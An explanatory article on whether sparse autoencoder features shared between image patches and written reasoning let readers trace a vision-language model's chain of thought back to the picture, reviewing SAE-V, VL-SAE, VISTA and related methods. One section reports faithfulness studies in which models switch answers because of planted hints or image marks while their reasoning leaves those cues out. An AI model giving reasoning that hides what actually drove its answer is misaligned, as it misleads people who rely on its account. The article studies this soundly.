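# Shared sparse features for images and written reasoning in multimodal models

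## What does it mean for an image and a line of reasoning to share a feature?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is on the table?", it might first write a few sentences of reasoning (there is a wooden table, something round and white is on it, and the object is hollow) and then answer "a bowl". Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Readers will want to know how much it has to do with the picture and with how the model reached its answer.

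As a multimodal model runs, it represents each piece of an image and each word of its reasoning as a list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder can rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from one large inventory. Ideally, these features are recognizable, such as "bowl" or "white". Some researchers argue that if the same feature appears in both a piece of the image and a sentence of the reasoning, a reader can trace the sentence back to the image. But "the same feature appears" can mean at least four different things, and only some of them support this argument.

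### Patches and words in one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). To handle images, most vision-language models add a second network, the vision encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual method. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list, multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds another vector that marks the patch's position. After several layers of processing, a small connecting network converts the results into vectors of the size the language model expects, and the language model then treats them as tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the open model Qwen2.5-VL, patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token".

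In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the encoder splits an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and pools these into 256 image tokens, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that the pooling is a plain average, which shrinks a 64 × 64 grid to 16 × 16. Each image token therefore corresponds to a square of 56 × 56 pixels. A bowl will usually span several of these squares, and a square at its rim will include some of the table. A token's vector can also hold traces of distant parts of the picture, because patches exchange information inside the encoder.

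Multimodal models differ in how they feed images to the language model. In its Qwen3-VL models, Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token and adds visual features from three levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder, in which a single matrix multiplication maps raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model. Images and words in that model go through the same layers from the start, whereas in models with an encoder, a separate network does much of the visual processing before image tokens enter the language model.

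The language model then processes the whole sequence layer by layer. The vector it computes for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so one picture produces 8,704 hidden states, and each token of the reasoning adds 34 more. Each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers.

### Why reasoning cannot reach back into the image

Tokens influence each other through attention: at each layer, a token's hidden state takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. Most language models restrict this to earlier tokens, a rule known as causal attention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Understanding*, write it as

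softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d), with Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if j > i.

The product QKᵀ contains a relevance score for every pair of tokens, and d is the size of the vectors. The mask M adds zero to the score when token j is token i or comes before it, and minus infinity when j comes later. The softmax then converts the scores into weights, giving every token after i a weight of exactly zero.

The image usually comes first in the sequence, followed by the question and then the reasoning. Under the usual causal mask, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the hidden states of the image tokens are the same whether the model goes on to write "bowl" or "helmet". In most models they do not depend on the question either, which Wang and colleagues regard as a defect. Their modified mask lets image tokens attend to the question but keeps the causal rule for generated text. Gemma 3 also relaxes the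 rule, but only among the image tokens of one picture.

If a "bowl" feature is active on an image patch and again in a later sentence, the sentence cannot have caused the activation on the patch. The overlap looks the same whether the activation in the sentence came from the patch or from text alone. The question may mention a bowl, for example, and the word "bowl" will presumably activate a bowl feature even in a model without an image.

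The layer at which a feature is found also matters. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard training loss scores only text prediction and has no term for keeping image content in the image tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested at which layers the image tokens matter in LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, by setting the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions of images, but after layer 12 it barely affected their coherence. Coherence is a weak test, since a fluent description of the wrong picture would pass, but the result suggests that most of the image information the model needs has reached the text tokens by the middle of the network. A feature found on an image patch at layer 24 may therefore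 be left over from earlier layers and no longer affect what the model writes.

### Two doubts about the written reasoning

None of this would be necessary if the chain of thought could be relied on to reflect the computation that produced the answer. The degree to which it does is called faithfulness, and a standard way to test it is to plant a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice text questions, with and without hints pointing to an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the lowest and highest rates among the models.

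When a model reasons about an image, we can also doubt whether its text matches the picture. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides a chain of thought into perception steps ("a white bowl stands on the table") and reasoning steps ("so someone has set the table"). Only the perception steps can be checked against the image. The paper shows models reaching right answers through steps that mention objects not in the image, and wrong answers after describing the image correctly.

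A word is grounded only if it depends on the part of the image it describes. A model can write "the bowl is white" and be right just because bowls are often white, so accuracy is not enough to show this. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) makes a related distinction between using the image at some point in reaching an answer and using it in the intermediate steps, and reports that chains of thought that mix pictures and text largely ignore the visual evidence.

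A small experiment by Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, shows both doubts at once. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colors of polygons and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option. In one scene, the model correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple without the marks but called it red with them, and its reasoning did not mention the marks. Across 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without marks, it chose the endorsed option in 44, and its reasoning omitted the marks in 40 of those. When the researchers also added a misleading text hint, the model answered wrongly in 49 scenes. Its reasoning mentioned only the text hint in 35 of these and neither cue in six, so the marks still went unmentioned in 41. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had already found that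 models rarely mention subtle biases in images compared with explicit ones in text.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues concede that their counts cannot distinguish a model that failed to register the marks from one that registered them but left them out of its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought cannot settle which happened, but examining the hidden states on the image tokens might.

### Directions, and more of them than there is room for

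A vector of 2,560 numbers means nothing to a human reader. The hope of making sense of it rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that a hidden state is a weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present:

x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₙφₙ

Here x is the hidden state, φᵢ is the direction for concept i, and zᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. For any one token, nearly all the z's are zero. There is decent evidence that models encode concepts in images linearly, as directions like these. Rajaram and colleagues averaged LLaVA-NeXT's hidden states over the image tokens and trained a linear classifier on the result. It identified the main object in photographs about as well as linear classifiers trained on dedicated vision models did. They also mention that language models seem to encode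 some concepts, such as the days of the week, nonlinearly.

A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks fit in more by using directions that are almost at right angles. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network represented only the two most important. When features were rarely active, it stored extra ones at oblique angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbors. If few features are active at a time, the network can filter out these faint signals.

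Sparse autoencoders were built mainly to deal with superposition, an explanation that several researchers challenged in 2026. The old complaint was that individual neurons, the single units of a network, respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in a well-known early image model. If they are right, sparse autoencoders aren't needed to separate a network's concepts. They could still be useful for comparing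 images with text, which requires only a shared set of readable coordinates, though neurons might work as well.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many, then rebuilds the hidden state from them. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version.

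Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder multiplies the hidden state x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). The output z has one entry per feature, usually many times more entries than x has. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its entry in z, to give the reconstruction x̂. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and the full set of features is called the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the sizes of the activations, and it drives most of them to zero during training.

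The TopK version replaces the penalty with a quota:

z = TopK(W_enc x)

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss can be the reconstruction error alone. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero. TopK avoids this, but it uses the same number of features for an image of a blank wall as for one of a crowded shelf.

Neither loss refers to concepts, images or text. A person or a language model adds labels such as "bowl" afterwards, by looking at what activates a feature and describing it.

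Here is an invented example with hidden states of three numbers and a dictionary of four features. One token, an image patch showing part of a white bowl, has hidden state (2.1, 0.9, −0.1). The other, the word "bowl" in the reasoning, has hidden state (1.4, −0.2, 1.1). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and its constants are all zero except the fourth feature's, which is −1.

| Feature | Direction | Activation on the patch | Activation on the word |
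|---|---|---|---|
| "bowl" | (1, 0, 0) | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| "white surface" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| "noun in a sentence" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.1 |
| "steam" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

The "steam" direction cannot be at right angles to all the others, because at most three directions can be mutually perpendicular in three dimensions. It picks up interference of 0.46 from the patch and 0.76 from the word, and adding the constant of −1 makes both negative. The reconstructions are (2.1, 0.9, 0) and (1.4, 0, 1.1), with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the L1 losses are 0.31 and 0.29.

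The hidden states of the image patch and the word have a cosine similarity of about 0.65, which measures how alike they are but doesn't identify what they share. Decomposing them into sparse features shows that both contain "bowl", while the patch also encodes whiteness and the word also encodes grammar.

TopK with k = 2 selects the same features. With k = 1 it keeps only "bowl" on each token, and the reconstruction errors rise to 0.82 and 1.25. At k = 2 the two tokens share one of the three features active on either token, while at k = 1 they share the only active feature. The model is the same in both cases, so an overlap percentage is suspect unless it is reported with the sparsity setting.

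### Four things "shared" can mean

The weakest claim is that one dictionary covers both image and text tokens, meaning that a single sparse autoencoder trained on both reconstructs both tolerably well. This shows very little about the model, because half the dictionary's features could activate only on image tokens and the other half only on text tokens.

A second, stronger claim is that the same feature is active on both, as "bowl" is in the table. Olson and colleagues saw this overlap in LLaVA 1.5 when images and text concerned the same concept, but they call the finding preliminary. The claim can be false even when the model handles the concept well in both images and text. I gave "bowl" one direction in the toy example, but a real model may use different directions for the pictured bowl and the written one. The autoencoder will then tend to give them separate features. *Same Concept,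 Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as "modality split".

A feature can be active on both an image and a line of reasoning without meaning the same thing in each. For example, a feature that responds to bowls in photographs and to the word "round" in text would activate on both a picture of a bowl and a sentence about its round rim. To check for this, Rajaram and colleagues had human raters describe what activated a feature in images and, separately, what activated it in text, then judge whether the two descriptions matched. Matches became more common in later layers.

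The most demanding claim is that the feature plays the same role in producing the answer in both cases. Researchers can test this by removing the feature's contribution from the hidden state (ablation) or adding to it (steering), then observing how the model's output changes. The LLaVA-NeXT results cast doubt on this claim. Matching meanings were most common in the later layers, where erasing the image tokens hardly changed the descriptions. When Rajaram and colleagues took directions for object classes from text and added them to image tokens, these directions steered the output no better than random vectors, so the model made no visible use of them there. Directions taken from images worked well.

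Evidence from text-only models supports the same conclusion. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one sparse autoencoder to compare a language model's hidden states when it answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. Ablating the features common to both lowered the probability of the answer far more than ablating other features at random. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. High overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely than its base rate.

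Reasoning is "inspectable" if a reader can see how it connects to the picture, which requires the last two claims together. If the feature doesn't have the same meaning in both places, its label is misleading for either the image or the text. If it doesn't do the same work in both, the reader has found only a resemblance between the picture and the text, which may have nothing to do with the answer. In the kitchen example, ablating "bowl" on the image tokens should weaken "bowl" in the reasoning and make the answer less likely. Ablating it in the reasoning should also make the answer less likely, and ablating some other feature of similar strength should have neither effect. Systems such as SegCompass, which claims inspectability most directly, have to meet that standard. For less demanding uses, the same meaning is enough to find pictures and passages about bowls, and features that are merely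 active on both can suggest places worth a closer check.

A missing match is also hard to interpret. If the reasoning mentions a bowl but no image token activates the "bowl" feature, the model may have hallucinated the bowl, or it may represent the bowl in the image with a different feature.

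## How are images and text put into one set of sparse features?

Whether a pictured bowl and the word "bowl" activate one feature or two depends on the model and on how researchers build the dictionary. They can train a sparse autoencoder on image and text tokens together and check which features activate on both. They can add a term to the training loss that rewards a picture and its caption for activating the same features. Or they can take a dictionary learned from text and train the multimodal model to fit it. Any of these methods can produce a "bowl" feature that activates on both the picture and the word. But that shared feature is evidence about how the original model works only if nothing in the training encouraged the picture and the word to share it.

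### One dictionary for both kinds of token

*SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the basic sparse autoencoder, with its ReLU and L1 penalty, and changed only the training data. The researchers ran 100,000 samples from OBELICS, a collection of web documents that mix text and images, through the open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B and trained the autoencoder on the hidden states at layer 16. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary has 65,536 features. The autoencoder handles image patches and words in the same way, and no term in its loss compares them. The researchers did the same for Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that turns images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with a dictionary of 131,072 features. Only about 30,000 features ever activated during training, less than half of even the smaller dictionary.

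For comparison, ordinary sparse autoencoders were also trained on text alone, and how well they handled images evidently depended on the model. In Chameleon, the text-trained version activated an average of 24,758 features per token on mixed data, against 50 for the version trained on both. Its reconstructions were worse than replacing every hidden state with zeros. In LLaVA-NeXT, the text-trained version stayed sparse, with about 95 active features against 193 for the mixed version, but it reconstructed the hidden states less well.

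Lou and colleagues then gave each feature a "cross-modal weight". For feature k, they found the five text tokens and the five image tokens that activated it most in a sample of 1,000 training examples, paired them by rank, and averaged the cosine similarities of their hidden states:

ωₖ = (1/5) Σᵢ cos(tᵢ, vᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the hidden state of the text token with rank i, and vᵢ is that of the image token with the same rank. Tokens are paired only by rank, so the top text token and the top image token usually come from different documents. In the toy example of the bowl, the patch and the word have a cosine similarity of 0.65, so if the "bowl" feature activated only on those two, its weight would be 0.65. The "white surface" feature would get a weight of zero because it activates on no text.

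The researchers filtered training data by scoring each example with the sum of the weights of its active features. Their dataset had 40,000 questions about images, with preferred and rejected answers. Training LLaVA-NeXT on the highest-scoring 20% gave 108% of the full set's benchmark result. A cruder filter, which counted the features active on at least one image token and one text token, did best with half the data and reached 115%.

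That is useful for choosing training data, but it is weak evidence that the features represent shared concepts. Both scores tend to rise with the number of active features, whatever those features mean, and a filter that only counted active features also generally beat random selection. In another test, the researchers kept only a quarter of the patches in ImageNet photographs and had the model classify what was left. When they kept the patches with the most active features, accuracy stayed close to 70%. Choosing patches by counting only the features shared with text worked less well.

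This design is attractive because it does not force images and text to share features. The presence or absence of shared features in the dictionary is therefore a finding about the model. Rajaram and colleagues' work on LLaVA-NeXT, described in the previous section, also uses this design.

Researchers have applied the same recipe to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for captions, and it gives each whole image and each whole caption a single vector. Its training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes others apart. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) trains a single TopK autoencoder on the outputs of both encoders. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) notes that attempts of this kind have mostly produced features for one modality or the other, even with a model trained to match images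 with captions. CLIP's loss helps explain this. It requires a photograph of a bowl to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even when images and captions occupy quite different regions of the space.

### Rewarding a picture and its caption for matching

One remedy is to lower the penalty when a picture and its caption share a feature. Suppose each needs an activation of 1 for "bowl". The ordinary L1 penalty is 2 whether they use one feature or two. A group penalty instead takes the square root of the summed squares of each feature's activations across the pair, then adds the results for all features. This gives √2, or about 1.41, if they share a feature and 2 if they don't. Training will therefore merge the features wherever reconstruction permits. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* takes its name from a penalty of this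 type.

*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further and redesigns the autoencoder around the match between images and text. It applies the method to CLIP-style models and to two vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL. For LLaVA 1.5, it averages the layer 29 hidden states separately over all image tokens and all text tokens, which gives one vector for each picture and one for each caption. This makes pairs easy to compare, but a reader can't use the averages to link a sentence to a part of the picture, because they don't record which patch showed the bowl or which word named it.

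The two averages are not directly comparable in a model like LLaVA, which nobody trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. So Shen and colleagues first train an auxiliary autoencoder that converts both averages into new vectors, v for the picture and l for the caption. Along with reconstruction terms, its loss includes a contrastive term, here for the picture:

−log [ exp(cos(v, l)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(v, lᵢ)/τ) ]

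The sum runs over other captions lᵢ in the same batch, and a second term does the same with picture and caption swapped. The loss falls as the picture becomes more similar to the right caption and less similar to the wrong ones. The researchers set the temperature τ to 0.07, so a caption with a cosine similarity 0.1 higher than another counts about four times as much.

Next comes the sparse autoencoder itself, with 32,768 features, of which TopK keeps 256. Feature i has a weight vector wᵢ, and its activation depends on the distance between the input and this vector after both are scaled to length one:

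zᵢ = 2 − √(2 − 2 cos(x, wᵢ))

The activation is 2 when the input points exactly along wᵢ and 0 when it points the opposite way. By the triangle inequality, a picture's distance to wᵢ and its caption's distance to wᵢ cannot differ by more than the distance between the picture and the caption. If their cosine similarity is 0.65, their activations on any feature can differ by up to 0.84, which is a loose limit on a scale from 0 to 2. At 0.95, the limit falls to 0.32. How closely their activations match therefore depends mostly on the earlier contrastive step, which brings the vectors together.

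Replacing cosine similarity with distance improved the results in Shen and colleagues' experiments. They say they chose distance because cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between two vectors' cosine similarities to wᵢ has the same upper limit as the difference between their distances to wᵢ. Distance and cosine also rank the features identically for any one input, so with the same weights TopK would select the same 256. The improvement must therefore come from how the activation values affect training.

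The last change is a separate decoder for each modality. Suppose the model's direction for a pictured bowl and its direction for the word "bowl" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A single decoder can give the "bowl" feature only one direction. The best compromise is halfway between the two, which leaves a fifth of each one's squared length unreconstructed. Lee and colleagues challenge the assumption, common in this area of research, that one direction serves both. Two decoders avoid the loss by giving the feature one direction for images and another for text. A "shared feature" in VL-SAE therefore links an image direction to a corresponding text direction, and the two may be very different.

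The researchers trained the autoencoders on CC3M, a set of 3 million captioned images, holding back a fifth for testing. To check the features, they gathered the images and texts that activated each one most, and used a CLIP-style model to measure how similar the images were to the texts. In a good set of features, this similarity is high within a feature and low between different features. For LLaVA 1.5, an ordinary autoencoder trained on both modalities scored 0.209 within features and 0.190 between them, a gap of 0.018. VL-SAE widened the gap to 0.043. When the researchers removed only the auxiliary autoencoder, the gap shrank to 0.005, smaller than the ordinary autoencoder's.

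For anyone who wants to learn about LLaVA, the most important of these results is the last one, that the new encoder and decoders made things worse without a network trained specifically to bring pictures and captions together. The agreement between VL-SAE's image and text features comes largely from training them to coincide, so it can't be treated as a discovery about the model.

Ten participants compared features from VL-SAE, the ordinary autoencoder trained on both modalities, and a pair of separate autoencoders, choosing the best of the three each time. For LLaVA 1.5, they chose VL-SAE in 64.1% of comparisons, the ordinary autoencoder in 35.8%, and the separate autoencoders in almost none. This last result is expected, since nothing makes feature 500 in one separate autoencoder resemble feature 500 in the other. Because participants had to pick one of the three, these results rank the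 methods but don't show whether any of the features were good.

VL-SAE can also help correct models that describe objects missing from an image. In one example, LLaVA 1.5 described a kitchen with ovens and stoves but added a microwave and a refrigerator that were not there. The features active on the image concerned ovens and stoves, while those active on the text concerned microwaves and refrigerators. To correct such mismatches, Shen and colleagues added the image's feature activations to the text's and used the result to adjust the model's choice of words. On the hardest version of POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, this raised LLaVA 1.5's accuracy from 78.7% to 83.6%, compared with 81.1% for a decoding method designed to reduce such errors.

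VL-SAE did less well in an outside comparison of methods for steering a model toward a concept. In *Through the LENS* (2026), people rated 20 outputs from each of four methods on fluency and on how well they expressed the concept. VL-SAE's median score was 0.31 on a three-point scale, about the same as the 0.30 for a simple method based on differences between average hidden states. Prompting alone scored 1.43. VL-SAE's features match well across images and captions, but in this test they gave little control over what the model wrote. The sample was small, however, and steering was never VL-SAE's main purpose.

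Shu and Li, in *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, also train a joint dictionary, the Joint Sparse Autoencoder, but test it more by intervention. It decomposes LLaVA's image and text activations together, and they find strongly correlated pairs of image and text units for concepts such as food and animals. In early layers these circuits were necessary for connecting the picture to its meaning, and in later layers they were increasingly sufficient to steer what the model generated. So it is better to intervene early to suppress a concept and late to add one. The early-layer result fits the LLaVA-NeXT experiment in which erasing the image tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of descriptions.

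A correlated pair is two matched features rather than one shared feature, and joint training makes some correlation likely. The interventions are better evidence than the correlations. If suppressing a feature changes what the model writes, the model was using something along that direction, regardless of how the researchers found it.

### Adding structure on the image side only

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, noticed that features learned from images are often messy. For example, a feature for a park bench also activated on patches of grass. They reasoned that cleaning up the image features would make features clearer in text too, since images and text share a dictionary. So they added penalties that apply only to image patches, and none that compares an image with a text.

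The method first divides each image into regions, by grouping patches that attend to each other and lie close together. For feature j and region g, let sⱼᵍ be the square root of the summed squares of the feature's activations over the patches in the region. With N features and G regions, the two penalties are:

Exclusive sparsity: (1/N) Σⱼ (Σ_g sⱼᵍ)²

Group sparsity: (1/G) Σ_g Σⱼ sⱼᵍ

In practice, exclusive sparsity and group sparsity both treat a feature as either on or off in each patch. Exclusive sparsity encourages features to specialize. Ignoring constant factors, a feature with s = 1 in each of three regions adds 3² = 9 to the penalty, while three features with s = 1 in one region each add 3 in total. However, this also penalizes a "bowl" feature for activating on two bowls in different parts of the picture. Group sparsity encourages patches in the same region to use the same features.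 One feature that covers all four patches of a region adds √4 = 2, while four features that cover one patch each add 4 in total.

Liao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with and without these penalties at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A vision-language model described what activated each feature in images. A language model then summarized those descriptions, summarized what activated the feature in text, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. The table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns, which are products of the preceding figures, give the share of all labeled features that had consistent meanings in images and text.

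| Layer | Labels for both modalities: ordinary | Structured | Consistent, among those: ordinary | Structured | Consistent, among all: ordinary | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 48.2 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 40.4 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 30.8 | 31.9 | 20.2 | 17.5 |

With structured training, consistency rose at every layer among features with labels for both modalities, as the paper emphasizes, but there were far fewer of these features. At layers 10, 15 and 20, a smaller share of the dictionary had a consistent meaning in both modalities. Structured training seems to have turned many mixed features into image features, which may make the features clearer but hardly counts as successful sharing.

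The ordinary autoencoder is a dictionary trained on both kinds of token, as in SAE-V. Most of its features activate on both, but only about three in ten of these mean the same thing in both. Some features respond to unrelated things in images and text. Liao and colleagues present one feature from the structured dictionary as a detector of pugs in images, but a footnote adds that it responds to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs in text.

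The evidence that the image features improved is also a little circular, because the same method defined the image regions for both the training penalties and the evaluation. At layer 15, the overlap between the patches that activate a feature and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Group sparsity was meant to make patches in the same region activate more similar sets of features, but in a separate test, this similarity was lower with both penalties (0.153) than with neither (0.199).

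### Reading images with a dictionary made for text

In 2024 Anthropic described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The company's researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder on text alone, but the feature also activated on photographs of the bridge. The match therefore came from the model, not from the autoencoder's training. Features learned from text are easier to label than features learned from images, so if they also work on images, researchers can reuse the labels.

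Features trained only on text often reconstruct image tokens poorly. Chameleon's text dictionary is an extreme case, with 24,758 active features per token. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the quality of reconstruction depends on the language model. In versions of Gemma 2 connected to a vision encoder in the usual way, text features reconstructed image tokens poorly in early layers and well only near the last layer. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, reconstruction was poor at every layer.

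Kravets and colleagues respond by changing the model. Their method, VISTA, keeps the vision encoder, the language model and the labeled text dictionary fixed, and trains only the projector, the small network that connects the encoder to the language model. The loss is:

L = L_CE + (1/|M|) Σ_{ℓ∈M} ‖SAE_ℓ(e_ℓ) − e_ℓ‖²

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting text, such as a caption. The hidden state of an image token at layer ℓ is e_ℓ, SAE_ℓ(e_ℓ) is its reconstruction from text features, and M is the set of layers where the researchers apply the new term. They trained on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of the kind used for LLaVA 1.5.

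The new loss term requires text features to reconstruct the image tokens, but it doesn't specify which features. This term would be just as low if pictures of dogs activated "cathedral". Any agreement between pictures and labels must therefore come from the caption loss and from what the language model already does with its features, which makes it a real result, unlike VL-SAE's agreement between pairs. But the researchers trained this model to be readable, so the result doesn't show that the same labels would be right for a vision-language model someone else had already built.

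The main measure is the matching rate. For each image and layer, a language model receives the image and the labels of the three most active features. If it judges that at least one label describes something visible, the image counts as a match. With the vision encoder DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 2 2B, VISTA tripled the matching rate on average. The standard is lenient, because if each label had an independent one-in-five chance of fitting something in a photograph, about half of all images would count as matches. The measure also does not account for where in the image a feature is active.

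A second test checked location. For features whose labels named an object in the picture, the researchers measured how often the image token that activated the feature most lay within the object's bounding box. It did in 92.7% of cases with the DINOv2 encoder, 70.2% with I-JEPA and only 20.1% with CLIP. Kravets and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training, which matches whole images with whole captions, does little to keep local details in place. Tracing a sentence about a cat back to a patch through such an encoder would usually lead to the wrong part of the picture, even if the feature were perfectly labeled. CLIP did better with larger language models, but never as well as DINOv2.

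The strongest evidence for VISTA comes from steering. In 100 photographs, the researchers edited only the image tokens that covered a particular object, either subtracting the text direction for that object or adding the direction for a different one. A language model then judged the new description. It gave 2 points if the object had disappeared or changed and the rest was accurate, 1 if the edit worked but the description contained invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. These are the average scores with Gemma 2 2B:

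| Vision encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2, directions from text became effective for steering image content. The best earlier methods, which steer with features learned from the vision encoder, scored 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. Even so, 49 of the 100 removals produced invented details. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model's output described a person there in a white shirt and red scarf. With CLIP, the extra loss made steering slightly worse.

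Only the columns for the ordinary projector describe an unadjusted model, and in those columns text directions had little effect. This agrees with what Rajaram and colleagues found in LLaVA-NeXT. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues report that steering vectors from text-only language models, some of them from sparse autoencoders, improve how the multimodal versions of those models handle images. This seems to contradict the other two results, but all three are compatible if a vector can improve a model's answers without being the direction the model uses to represent what is in the picture.

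Kravets and colleagues justify the approach partly by the resources needed to train and label dictionaries. They point out that Gemma Scope, Google's set of text dictionaries for its Gemma models, took about 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and that relabeling the features of Gemma 2 2B alone would take around half a million requests to a language model. The point about labeling is more persuasive, because a researcher who needs a dictionary for only one layer can train it with much less computation. Lou and colleagues used eight GPUs, and Shen and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card.

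### Concepts chosen first, and sparsity built into the model

A researcher can also start from the labels. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, begin with a list of 15,000 concepts, retrieve more than 400,000 images with captions to illustrate them, and summarize the activations they produce in the model as one direction per concept. That is about 27 examples each. Given a new hidden state x, sparse coding then looks for a few of these directions that reconstruct it, typically by minimizing

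‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where dᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is how much of it to use. This is nearly the loss of a sparse autoencoder. The difference is that the directions are fixed, and a search finds the activations afresh for each hidden state, with no trained encoder to produce them in one step. Luo and colleagues also use the directions as a starting point for training a sparse autoencoder, whose features then get labels automatically, and use the result to steer models away from unsafe outputs.

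Starting from a list of concepts avoids features that nobody can name, but it limits the method to concepts on the list. If a model relies on something that isn't listed, sparse coding will describe the hidden state with the nearest listed concepts. The method also assumes from the start that images and text share features. Averaging over examples of a concept always produces a direction, even when the model represents the pictures and the captions in quite different ways.

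Other researchers make the model itself sparse, so it doesn't need an autoencoder later. The individual coordinates of CLIP's vectors have no special meaning, because its loss depends only on the similarities between vectors, and rotating all image and caption vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged. This changes if the coordinates cannot be negative. Two vectors can then be similar only if some of the same coordinates are large in both, and a picture and a caption with no active coordinates in common have a similarity of zero. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* includes a version of CLIP with this constraint among the models it compares, because earlier work had found that the constraint produces very sparse and more interpretable features.

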